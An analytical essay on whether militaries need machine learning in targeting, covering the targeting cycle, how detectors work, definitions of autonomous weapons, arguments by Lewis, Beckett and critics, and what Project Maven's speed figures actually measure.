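# Do militaries need machine learning in targeting? Speed, data volume and autonomy in critical functions

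## What are targeting, machine learning and autonomy in critical functions?

Targeting is the process by which a military chooses what to attack, picks a means of attack and checks the result. Most of it is staff work, in which analysts study images and intercepted signals, planners and lawyers review lists of targets, and a commander approves or rejects what they propose. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Militaries began using it in earnest for targeting after 2017, when the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, a programme to search drone video automatically. Weapons that select and strike a target without further input from an operator are decades older. A military can have either machine learning or such weapons without the other, although people often argue about them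 as if they were one development.

### The targeting cycle

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the targeting cycle into six phases. Staffs repeat these phases throughout a campaign and may run them in parallel.

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance: which kinds of target come first, what counts as adequate identification, and who may approve what.
2. Analysts develop targets. They work out how an enemy system functions (a missile force, say, with its launchers, resupply vehicles, fuel stores and roads) and open an electronic folder on each candidate. A board then validates the candidates against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when forces may shoot. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools.
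3. Specialists match weapons to the target's weak points and estimate the harm to people and property nearby.
4. The commander approves, amends or refuses the list, and staff assign aircraft, guns and sensors to it. The list may well be longer than the forces available can handle, so planners draw a cut line across it.
5. Units plan their missions and carry them out.
6. Analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

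Machine learning has possible uses in most of these phases. A language model can condense a folder of reports into a page. Other software can rank candidate targets, propose a weapon for each, or compare images from before and after a strike. The Joint Chiefs set one limit, which is that a numerical estimate alone must not settle whether to authorise a strike that may kill civilians. Skilled attention was scarce in this process even before detection software was added, and the Joint Chiefs advise against sending every target to the intelligence agencies for extra vetting, because that would strain the agencies' capacity and draw effort away from the risky cases.

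Deliberate targeting covers attacks that staff plan in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or change in importance, during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* distinguishes the two by the time available and warns against equating deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Planners can often schedule an attack on a mobile target, while a bridge can become urgent overnight if enemy troops reach it sooner than expected. Staff may also combine the two by planning an attack on a known missile launcher and then waiting for it to appear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to both but accept that a target which appears at short notice may get a less detailed description before the attack.

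### How a detector learns

The basic machine-learning tool for finding vehicles in video is the object detector. People first draw a box around each object of interest in thousands of images and attach a label, such as launcher, tanker or bus. The detector is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations containing millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program runs the network on a labelled image and measures how far its boxes and labels are from the human ones, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the errors become small, and engineers test the detector on labelled images they held back from training.

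This procedure trains the network to recognise patterns of pixels that went with the word "launcher" in one collection of pictures, without teaching it what a launcher is for. Snow, camouflage netting, an unfamiliar camera angle or a vehicle type missing from the collection can cause errors.

The network gives each box a score, commonly between 0 and 1. Engineers can treat the score as a probability only if they have checked that it matches how often the boxes are correct, for example that about 70 per cent of boxes scored 0.7 are correct. The check holds only for images like those they used. Somebody must also choose a threshold, and the software raises an alert whenever a score is at or above it.

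In an invented example, a video frame shows four vehicles. The detector gives "launcher" scores of 0.91 to a launcher in the open, 0.74 to a fuel tanker, 0.58 to a second launcher under netting and 0.33 to a bus. With *t* = 0.8, it flags the launcher in the open but misses the one under netting. With *t* = 0.5, it flags both launchers and the tanker. No threshold catches both launchers without also flagging the tanker. Better training can reduce this overlap in scores but rarely removes it. The right threshold therefore depends on what follows an alert. A low threshold can be acceptable if an analyst checks every alert and can reject false alarms, but if a weapon fires on the alert, the same threshold endangers the tanker's driver.

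### One vehicle through the kill chain

The kill chain, the steps for a single target, is part of the fifth phase of the cycle. American officers know it by the phrase "find, fix, track, target, engage and assess". The phrase grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force's chief of staff. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), he said in October 1996 that early in the 21st century it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. Others later added "engage" and "assess".

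Suppose a drone is filming a road outside a town, and a detector draws a box around a long vehicle and gives it a score of 0.74. At this stage, the Joint Chiefs of Staff would call the vehicle only an "emerging target". In the find step, staff must work out whether it is a target they had already planned for, a new one that needs quick action, one that can wait for deliberate targeting, or no target at all. Staff keep looking if they cannot tell which of these it is.

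To fix the vehicle, operators point other sensors at it until they have a positive identification and a location exact enough for a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay exposed. Software can help by fusing feeds, which means working out that a radar return, a radio signal and a shape in the video all come from one object. A matching error can attribute a launcher's radio signal to an unrelated lorry.

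Tracking means following the vehicle as it moves. A tracking program links the box around the vehicle in one frame to the box in the next. If the vehicle drives under trees and three vehicles come out, the program can suggest which one is the original. If staff lose the vehicle, they have to fix its position again, and may have to find it again first.

The decision to strike is made in the step that doctrine confusingly calls "target". Staff check the vehicle against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They choose a weapon, estimate the harm to bystanders, clear the airspace and obtain approval. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this can take a long time because there are so many requirements to satisfy. Software can rank the vehicle against other targets, suggest which aircraft and bomb to use, and summarize the relevant reports for the officer who approves the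 strike.

To engage the target, a headquarters sends an order that a crew must receive and understand. Checks on the vehicle's identity continue during the attack, since a bus may pull up alongside. The weapon may use terminal guidance, which means it steers itself over the last stretch to the target that a person has chosen. Afterwards, analysts assess whether it hit and make a first estimate of the damage. A confirmed miss can justify a second attack.

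According to the Joint Chiefs, finding, fixing, tracking and assessing rely mostly on sensors and surveillance, while targeting and engaging rely on labour, forces and decisions. A detector can speed up the sensor-heavy steps, but it does not directly speed up an approval that is waiting for a lawyer or a free aircraft.

*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike in Baghdad on 7 April 2003, during the Iraq war, after someone reported seeing Saddam Hussein in a residential district at about 2 p.m. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber received a new course, and by 3 p.m. the strike had left a large crater. US soldiers captured Saddam alive in December, so the strike had missed him despite its speed. For such fleeting targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend two measures, neither of which needs machine learning: making as many decisions as possible beforehand, and giving authority to the command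 post with the best information and direct contact with the crews.

### Who selects and who attacks

The term "critical functions", which is central to much of the debate, comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based organisation that promotes the laws of war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the ICRC's record of an expert meeting, defines a weapon's critical functions as selecting and attacking targets. Navigation is not included, so a drone whose only autonomous function is flying itself home has no autonomy in its critical functions.

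All the software that handled the launcher above forms a decision-support system, as long as a person decides on the attack. Such a system detects, ranks or recommends. The ICRC does not object to that role as such. Its *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* says that AI should support human decisions, not impair or replace them. The term "decision support" means only that a person makes the decision, however much or little thought they give it.

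In another arrangement, often called a human "on the loop" by engineers, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by AWS* that it entered service in 1980 and searches for and detects targets autonomously. No sailor has to approve each burst. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive governing American policy, requires that the operator of a supervised weapon be able to intervene before it does unacceptable damage. The usefulness of this safeguard depends on how many seconds the operator has to intervene.

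The Phalanx, an automatic gun, is also an example of what officers call force protection, meaning measures that reduce harm to a military's own personnel, equipment and bases. Other such measures, including armour, shelters, decoys and remotely driven vehicles, involve no autonomy in critical functions.

Finally, a weapon can select and attack a target when nobody can intervene. A loitering munition, an armed drone that circles until its sensor matches something to a stored description, works this way if it flies beyond radio contact in an autonomous mode. So does a landmine, with a far cruder sensor. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that human operators still supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time, that many of these weapons are fixed in place, and that they are usually used against missiles, radars and warships. It also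 reports a trend towards looser limits on where militaries use them and against what.

### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon system

The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes supervised weapons like the Phalanx, because the operator can override them but does not have to act. The ICRC uses nearly the same words, and adds that after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the attack when it matches a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where.

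Neither definition requires a weapon to use machine learning. The ICRC says this explicitly, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, notes that the US categories depend on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. It adds that states have not agreed on a definition for use in international forums.

The ICRC and American definitions differ on borderline cases. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas the American directive does not apply to them. The directive also has a middle category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. If an officer selects one column of tanks and fires a missile that chooses among them by itself, the weapon is semi-autonomous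 in American terms. Its status under the ICRC definition is less clear, because locking on to a pre-defined target does not make a weapon autonomous, but here the sensor uses a target profile to determine which tank the missile hits. Even the American reading is unsettled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear how the department interprets "specific target groups", which might in theory cover a drone whose computer vision identifies a particular formation. People who agree on how the missile works can therefore still disagree about whether a military that fires it "uses autonomous weapons".

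### The claims in dispute

One claim is that militaries need machine learning to help people find targets, because targets appear only briefly and sensors collect more data than staff can read. Critics answer that faster detection also produces more alerts to check and leaves less time to check them. A second claim is that a machine must select and attack the target, because a person would respond too slowly, would lose contact with the weapon when the enemy jams its radio link, or would have to be in danger to do the job. Critics respond that militaries can protect their soldiers and hit most targets in time while a person still makes the decision. Accepting the first claim does not require accepting the second, which needs separate evidence that there are situations in which waiting for a human decision would mean losing the target or lives on one's own side, and in which no other remedy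 would work.

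## Why do some argue that militaries must use machine learning to find targets?

*Capturing Flying Insects* (Lewis, 2016) gave an early and plain version of the argument. Charlie Lewis was a cyber operations officer in the US Army, and his title refers to how the brown bat hunts. Most predators, he wrote, close on their prey by holding a constant bearing, which works if the prey moves predictably. That method fails against an insect that darts out of the leaves for a moment and flies erratically, so the bat finds and follows it by sonar. Lewis thought that American targeting staffs were still using methods suited to predictable targets.

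### Lewis's premises

Lewis wrote an essay and not a proof, but his reasoning comes to this:

1. Targets show themselves only briefly. Insurgents live among civilians and come into view when they move or communicate, and a war between large armies would be faster than any before it.
2. Sensors and informants deliver more data than staffs can read and interpret.
3. Military hierarchies decide slowly. The decision usually falls to one commander, who is fully engaged in only two steps of the targeting cycle and stands at some distance from the analysis.
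4. Adversaries adapt. Insurgent networks re-form after losses, and Russia in Ukraine combined good troops with propaganda to conceal what it intended.
5. Machine learning finds patterns in large amounts of data faster and more accurately than people do, and it improves with experience.

Lewis concludes that the US military must build machine learning into targeting if it wants to win wars, and that otherwise it will fall behind its adversaries. This conclusion also depends on the premise that no other remedy would work, which Lewis states only in passing, while discussing the more successful of his two historical cases.

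Lewis discusses the failure at Tora Bora, the mountain area of Afghanistan where US forces and allied militias closed in on al-Qaeda's leaders in late 2001. He writes that local informants and commanders on the ground had worked out roughly where the leaders were and how to block their escape into Pakistan. But Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and General Tommy Franks refused a ground operation and kept bombing, and Osama bin Laden got away. Lewis adds that Senate investigators later found many failures of human bias and slow decision-making.

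This supports the premise about hierarchies but gives little support to the conclusion. People had found the target, at least roughly, but lacked permission. A detector running on drone video might have located it more precisely, and perhaps that would have changed Rumsfeld's mind, but Lewis gives no reason to think that doubt about the location held him back.

The success is the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) under General Stanley McChrystal, which hunted insurgent networks in Iraq. McChrystal set out to shorten "blinks", the gaps between receiving information and acting on it. He connected agencies that had kept their intelligence apart, so that a report which meant nothing to one analyst could reach another who understood it, and his teams used what they learned at one target to locate the next. People did all of this. Lewis says he does not simply recommend more JSOCs because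 the arrangement relied on trained, experienced staff, which made it hard and costly to expand. This is the missing premise, and it is plausible, but it suggests only that machine learning may be a cheaper way to get some of what JSOC got. Lewis needs the stronger claim that there is no other way.

### The comparison with high-frequency trading

Lewis cites high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell securities within millionths of a second, as evidence that machines can do the work. Traders and targeting staffs both face large, shifting streams of data. A trading firm gives its program a strategy, as a commander gives guidance, and sets limits on losses, as rules of engagement limit the use of force. A person watches the results and can stop the program.

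Lewis grants that finance differs from war but thinks the markets have shown people to be slower and less accurate than machines. The difference matters more than he allows, because software that improves with experience needs to be told how its earlier choices turned out, and that information is hard to get in war. A trading program gets an undisputed result almost at once, while a targeting staff may wait days to learn what a strike hit and may never learn which targets it overlooked. After the Baghdad strike of April 2003, there was no conclusive proof of the miss until December.

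One of his examples involves no machine learning. He writes that a computer could recognise a building as a hospital by querying an aid organisation's database, whereas today a commander has to happen to know it. That would be useful, but ordinary software can do this lookup as long as somebody keeps the database up to date.

### A millionth of a second, with a commander to confirm

Lewis promises "decisions in one-millionth of a second". He also promises that commanders will confirm orders before anyone sends them, just as an artillery officer confirms a computer's firing calculations before a fire mission.

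The two promises cannot both hold for the same decision. Suppose software chooses a target and a weapon in a millionth of a second, and a commander then takes ten seconds to read and approve the order, which would be quick. The decision takes 10.000001 seconds. If the software needed one second, the decision would take 11. Making the software a million times faster saves about 9 per cent of the total time, and no further improvement to it can bring the total below ten seconds.

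The promises are compatible if they concern different decisions. Software can make many small choices at machine speed, such as which video frames to discard and which shape to flag as a launcher, while the commander decides at human speed whether to attack. Lewis probably means this, since he writes that the commander can still pull the trigger and that machine learning "just assists". But then the comparison with high-frequency trading doesn't support the speed he promises, because nobody at a trading firm approves each trade. A person watches the program and can halt it, much as a ship's crew supervises a Phalanx gun. The safeguard Lewis describes is closer to artillery practice, in which an officer approves every mission beforehand.

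### Why help with analysis does not require autonomous attack

If all of Lewis's premises are true, they show that militaries need help with analysis. They leave open whether a weapon should perform the critical functions. Let *a* be the time staff need to find and identify a target, *h* the time a person needs to decide on the attack, *w* the time the weapon needs to arrive, and *e* the time for which the target stays exposed. The attack comes in time if

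*a* + *h* + *w* ≤ *e*

In a hypothetical example, a launcher stays in the open for 20 minutes. Analysts need 15 minutes to find it in the video, an officer needs 4 to decide whether to attack, and the weapon needs 6 to arrive. The total is 25 minutes, so the attack fails. If a machine learning detector cuts the search to 3 minutes, the total falls to 13, and the officer still has 4 minutes to decide. If the military instead removes the officer but doesn't speed up the search, the total is 21 minutes and the attack still fails.

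Autonomy in critical functions becomes necessary under narrower conditions. The search and the weapon's flight must together fit into the time the target is exposed, the human decision must push the total beyond that time, and there must be no other way to make all three fit. Commanders can often shorten the decision (*h*) by settling the criteria for an attack in advance, shorten the flight (*w*) by keeping a weapon nearby, or lengthen the exposure (*e*) by following the target when it moves off. Lewis's example of a bat obscures these options, because a bat finds and eats the insect in one movement.

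### Project Maven

Less than eight months after Lewis's essay, the Pentagon acted on the part of the argument about analysis. In the Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (26 April 2017), Deputy Secretary Robert Work wrote that the department had to "move much faster" and to integrate machine learning more effectively to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries. He wanted the new team to quickly turn the department's enormous volume of data into usable intelligence.

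The first task Work set the team was modest by comparison. For the campaign against Islamic State, it was to supply software that detected and classified objects in drone video and alerted analysts to them. The team would also organise the labelling of training data and add the software to existing programmes in 90-day sprints. None of these tasks involved releasing weapons. Breaking Defense's *DSD Work Unleashes AI on Intel Data* (2017) reported that analysts had more video than they could handle, and also said that this was no AI "with its finger on the launch button".

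The officers in charge of Maven talked about a shortage of labour. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, its director, told a conference that hiring 1,000 more intelligence analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017). This supports the missing premise better than anything in Lewis, though Shanahan headed the programme meant to make that hiring unnecessary. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, wanted each analyst eventually to do two or perhaps three times as much work, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* (2017). The software would begin with 38 classes of object. Cukor also said in one talk that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon" and that the United States was in "an AI arms race".

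Cukor's goal concerns throughput, the number of targets that staff process in a given time, while Lewis's fleeting insurgent is a problem of latency, the time one target takes to pass through the kill chain. An analyst who covers three video feeds instead of one may find three times as many vehicles without getting any of them approved sooner. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Maven, which began with six people, soon had software in use against Islamic State and that intelligence staff praised it strongly. Their praise is some evidence that the tools helped with the video, but it doesn't show much about latency, which people have since measured more directly.

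### What delayed attacks on Islamic State

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Automatic Target Recognition to Accelerate Deliberate Targeting* (2020), Gary Beckett, a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve, found that deliberate targeting could not keep up with the campaign that gave Maven its first task. He interviewed five officers who knew the process at first hand, from lieutenant colonel to major general, and compared their accounts with a memoir and an unpublished history of the air war. One general recalled failing for weeks to get US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, to approve the choice of weapons. Beckett blamed the delays on too little intelligence capacity, too few surveillance assets and redundant vetting.

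Beckett interviewed only five officers, and his questions prompted some of their answers. He asked each officer whether AI could play any role in targeting, so it means little that all five named steps that suited it. Their descriptions of the delays are more informative.

Limited intelligence capacity is the bottleneck that machine learning could most plausibly relieve. Staff had to combine four or five feeds of overhead imagery with intercepted communications and informants' reports, and one officer said that the intelligence apparatus could not keep up with the incoming data. Maven's detectors were built for this work. But the one interviewee who did not describe intelligence as a bottleneck had supported the battle of Mosul, which was then the coalition's main effort. This is only one officer's answer, but it suggests that the shortage eased without new software where commanders concentrated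 their people and sensors.

The shortage of surveillance assets is harder to fix with software. Generals had to meet to decide who got the drones. As demand for the aircraft rose, the coalition also had to ration the Hellfire missiles they carried, and giving priority to Iraq left operations in Syria short. Beckett argues that automatic recognition would let each aircraft find more targets in less time, which would in effect enlarge the fleet. He may well be right about searching wide areas, but the software would not free a drone that has to stay over one house for a day to establish who lives there, and it would not increase the supply of missiles.

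Vetting is mostly a question of who has the authority to approve a strike. Early in the campaign, Central Command vetted targets from nearly 7,000 miles away. Two years later, according to one interviewee, targets still passed through at least seven entities. Another said that separate offices repeated the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the estimate of harm to civilians. Coalition partners added their own requirements. Machine learning could help assemble each file, and a shared database could keep offices from repeating each other's work, but software cannot settle which of the seven entities has the right to approve a strike. Beckett suggests that automatic recognition might even abolish the existing vetting process, but identifying a lorry perfectly does not establish that attacking it is lawful or that the Iraqi government will accept the attack.

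The officers devised a procedural remedy, which they called "Planned Dynamic". It bypassed joint doctrine and produced strikes in as little as three hours. They may have saved some of the time by skipping scrutiny, and Beckett does not compare how often the new procedure and the standard one went wrong. But he recommends adding the new one to doctrine once others have shown that it is viable.

Beckett's evidence does not match his hopes for the technology. He writes that skilled operators now identify targets in radar images within seconds, and that this will be too slow for a war in which machines need nanoseconds. But in the campaign he studied, approval took days or weeks, so saving a few seconds would have made no noticeable difference. He also proposes exercises in which the human role shrinks as the risk of the operation rises, until high-risk operations run with no person in the loop,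 in case a future war requires it. Yet he insists that lethal attack should always remain a human decision. His case study does not support removing the person. The vetting was slow because many people approved the same strike in turn, and the natural remedy is to have fewer people approve each strike.

### The argument from competition

Beckett falls back on the threat of a future enemy, as most advocates do when there is little evidence from past wars. Suppose two artillery forces can each destroy the other, and whichever completes its kill chain first survives. A force that needs ten minutes loses to one that needs eight, even if ten minutes was fast enough against every earlier opponent. On this view, targeting has to be faster than the enemy's, whatever its absolute speed, so if the enemy uses machine learning, everyone else must too.

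The United States now holds this view officially. In his AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote on 9 January that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to become an "AI-first" force and to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that do not quite do what people intend. His under secretary Emil Michael said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", in GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

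The speed Hegseth calls for in his memorandum is mostly speed of adoption. He wants commercial AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release, monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy their software, and a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. He addresses speed in combat through a project named Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Faster adoption need not make targeting faster, since a military can install a new model every month and still send each target through seven offices. Hegseth's claim that slowness is the greater danger is also an instruction to his staff, and he gives no estimate of either risk. He describes the agents as decision support, so even he does not claim that a machine must decide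 on the attack.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer 2017) quotes Robert Work as saying in 2016, a year before he founded Maven, that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except in things that "go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. He added that the country might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how to compete. Rodriguez, who later interviewed the weapons analyst Paul Scharre, quotes a sharper version, in which Work asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. This question is a difficulty for anyone who expects human control to survive because it produces better decisions, since the side with better judgement in an artillery duel may be destroyed before it can use it.

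### A race that makes its own speed

The usual reply is that each side has to get faster largely because the other is trying to keep up with it. Suppose both artillery forces start with a kill chain of 30 minutes. One cuts it to 10 and has a 20-minute lead until the other does the same. Neither then has a lead, and both have 20 fewer minutes in which somebody might notice a mistake, such as a fuel tanker identified as a launcher.

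Scharre, who once led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, has made this reply for years. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he denied that an AI arms race exists, but warned that military competition could speed up warfare and cause people to lose control over it, and that states which believe in a race may cut corners on testing. In his memorandum, Hegseth tells officials to remove "blockers" in testing and certification, which gives that last warning some support. Scharre told 80,000 Hours, however, that it might take several decades before war moves too fast for people to manage.

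His favourite illustration is the stock market, which Lewis had used to make the opposite case. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered in one afternoon. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traced the plunge to a routine sale. An investment firm wanted to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in prices. An earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours. This time the firm used a program that set its pace by trading volume and ignored price and time, and the sale finished in 20 minutes with no human participation, as the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported.

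High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume, and the firm's program responded by selling faster. Some trading programs then withdrew, leaving fewer buyers. The contracts lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to the part of the inquiry covered in Mother Jones' *What Caused the Flash Crash* (2010). At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in them for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices steadied, even though the firm's program kept selling until 2:51. The investigators found no manipulation, and the harm came from how the programs reacted to one another.

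Lewis knew about the crash and thought that having a commander confirm targets would prevent a similar failure. A person who had to approve every batch of contracts probably would have stopped the sale. But high-frequency firms became fast by giving up such approval, so militaries can have Lewis's safeguard only by giving up the speed. The fall ended because the exchange could halt every trader at once. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such circuit breakers, and he warned of a "flash war".

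Physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer describe how autonomous weapons could escalate a crisis between two states. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on these weapons. In their scenario, two autonomous swarms operate close to each other while both governments fear an attack. The software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed. One swarm's software misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and evades or fires, and the opposing swarm reacts. Neither military could have rehearsed the encounter. During Cold War false alarms of nuclear attack, people had between about ten minutes and several hours to double-check, and they held back each time. No authority above the two states could pause the fighting, as an exchange can pause trading.

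The scenario is speculative and requires both sides to have weapons that attack without waiting for a human decision. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the mechanism would not operate against an opponent who lacks such weapons. The scenario also isn't an argument against Maven as Work designed it. If software sorts video for an analyst and an officer then decides, the officer interrupts the chain reaction, unless pressure for speed has reduced that decision to a reflex. The reply is therefore a strong response to Work's worry about machines with lethal authority, but a weak argument against using machine learning to search.

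It also gives little guidance to a government acting alone. If a rival accelerates anyway, staying slow does not recover the lost minutes, so Altmann and Sauer call for a treaty rather than unilateral restraint. They also accept that some speed does not come from the race in software. People defending against incoming missiles and mortar shells can have no time to react, because a shell's flight is short whatever software either army uses.

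### Would such wars be fast at all?

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay question the assumption, shared by Hegseth and his critics, that AI speeds up war. They argue that an enemy facing a force with good targeting software has every reason to avoid the kind of fight in which the software excels. It can adopt tactics that were missing from the training data, corrupt the data, spread disinformation, or place its forces where an attack would be morally and politically damaging. It can also leave the opposing army alone and try to weaken the alliances and public support behind it. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect that wars may drag on with ambiguous results.

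They use Lewis's fourth premise against his argument. If adversaries adapt to human analysts, they will adapt to detectors too. A network trained to recognise last year's launchers must then be retrained on new examples, which somebody must first collect and label.

Goldfarb and Lindsay add that when militaries mechanised movement and firepower, and later digitised data collection, the strain moved to other parts of the decision process, which often needed more people. They expect machine learning to have the same effect, because as predictions become easier to produce, people have more decisions to make about what those predictions are worth. Beckett's officers had already met a similar problem, since targets had to wait for the vetting offices however quickly analysts found them. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay again forecast uncertainty, friction within organisations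 and "chronic controversy". In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay complained that futurists put future weapons into present-day wars, as if the wars would not change in response.

All of this is reasoning from economics and military history, not measurement, and Goldfarb and Lindsay allow that AI may make war faster after all. The disagreement is partly about what gets faster. A forecast for urban warfare in War on the Rocks combines the two views, predicting "faster fights but longer wars". It expects software that finds targets and passes orders quickly to speed up individual engagements, and robots that protect and supply troops to let both sides keep fighting for longer.

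If that is right, leaders who believe that speed brings victory may be dangerously wrong. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors have often started wars because a new technology made them expect a quick and easy win, and that AI may be especially likely to encourage this. A government could go to war because its kill chain is faster, win most of the early engagements, and still be fighting years later against an enemy who has learned to hide from the software. But even in a long war, a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument does not weaken the case for speed in such engagements.

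## How much faster has machine learning made targeting?

American staffs now use Project Maven's products at most steps of the kill chain, not only to search drone video. Officials and contractors have credited it with gains of ten, fifty and a hundred times. Some of these figures measure the number of possible targets that software proposes, while others measure the number of staff in a headquarters or the number of targets that aircraft and missiles hit. A large gain on one measure may produce only a small gain on another.

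### From a detection to a strike option

More than one product is now called Maven. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguishes NGA Maven, which analyses images for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), from the Maven Smart System, which shows planners every kind of intelligence on one screen. The data company Palantir built the Maven Smart System after Google, an early partner in the project, withdrew in 2018 over employee protests.

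*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a target moves through the system. The software first gathers data. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024, and their data appears on a single map. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a target, the software lists nearby aircraft and other weapons, and a recommendation algorithm ranks them. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an army version that also sends the strike request up the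 chain of command for approval.

Machine learning does only part of this work. Comparing distances and fuel is ordinary arithmetic, and sending a request from an analyst to a commander doesn't require a neural network. Cukor, Maven's former chief, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people had moved detections by hand among eight or nine separate systems. If they are right, a shared database would have saved a lot of time even without any detectors. None of the public figures separates the effect of the database from that of the detectors, so any figure for Maven's speed is at best an upper limit on what machine learning contributed.

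The detectors were also weak at first. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project, said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that Microsoft early on gave up finer categories and labelled only "people" and "vehicles". Experienced drone analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. Manson says the algorithms improved, especially after 2022, when the United States began helping Ukraine find Russian equipment. Soldiers told Probasco that one detector got worse when the weather changed and they worked with its developers to improve it.

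More recently, Palantir added large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots. So far it has used Anthropic's Claude, though Anthropic and the Pentagon are now in dispute over limits on Claude's use. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the NGA, told Manson that these models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, suggest courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

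The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Staff evidently want the system, but these figures don't measure the speed of targeting.

### What the headline figures count

The most quoted figures for output come from Manson. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she said that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. An anonymous NGA official in her book, whom CSIS cites, credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Together these would be a fiftyfold gain, from about 100 targets a day. The two accounts are consistent, perhaps because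 they have a common origin. It is unclear from either what "processing" a target means. If it means producing a candidate for staff to examine, 5,000 a day may lead to only a few hundred attacks.

The figure of 1,000 an hour first referred to human decisions and later to software recommendations. Probasco wrote in August 2024 that army leaders hoped firing units would one day make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth (2025), speaking as the NGA's director in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, still called this a "vision" that the Army was trying to meet. An article on SoylentNews (2026), which credits The Register, reports that Whitworth told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. If these reports are accurate, the software can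 now generate recommendations as fast as the Army hoped its units would make decisions, but that isn't evidence that the units can decide that fast.

Probasco also wrote that the 18th Airborne Corps had used the Maven Smart System to match the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people, where the older cell had more than 2,000. Whitworth later said the corps could "match and even exceed" the older cell. Doing the same work with a hundredth of the staff would save labour, but it would not necessarily mean finishing any single target sooner.

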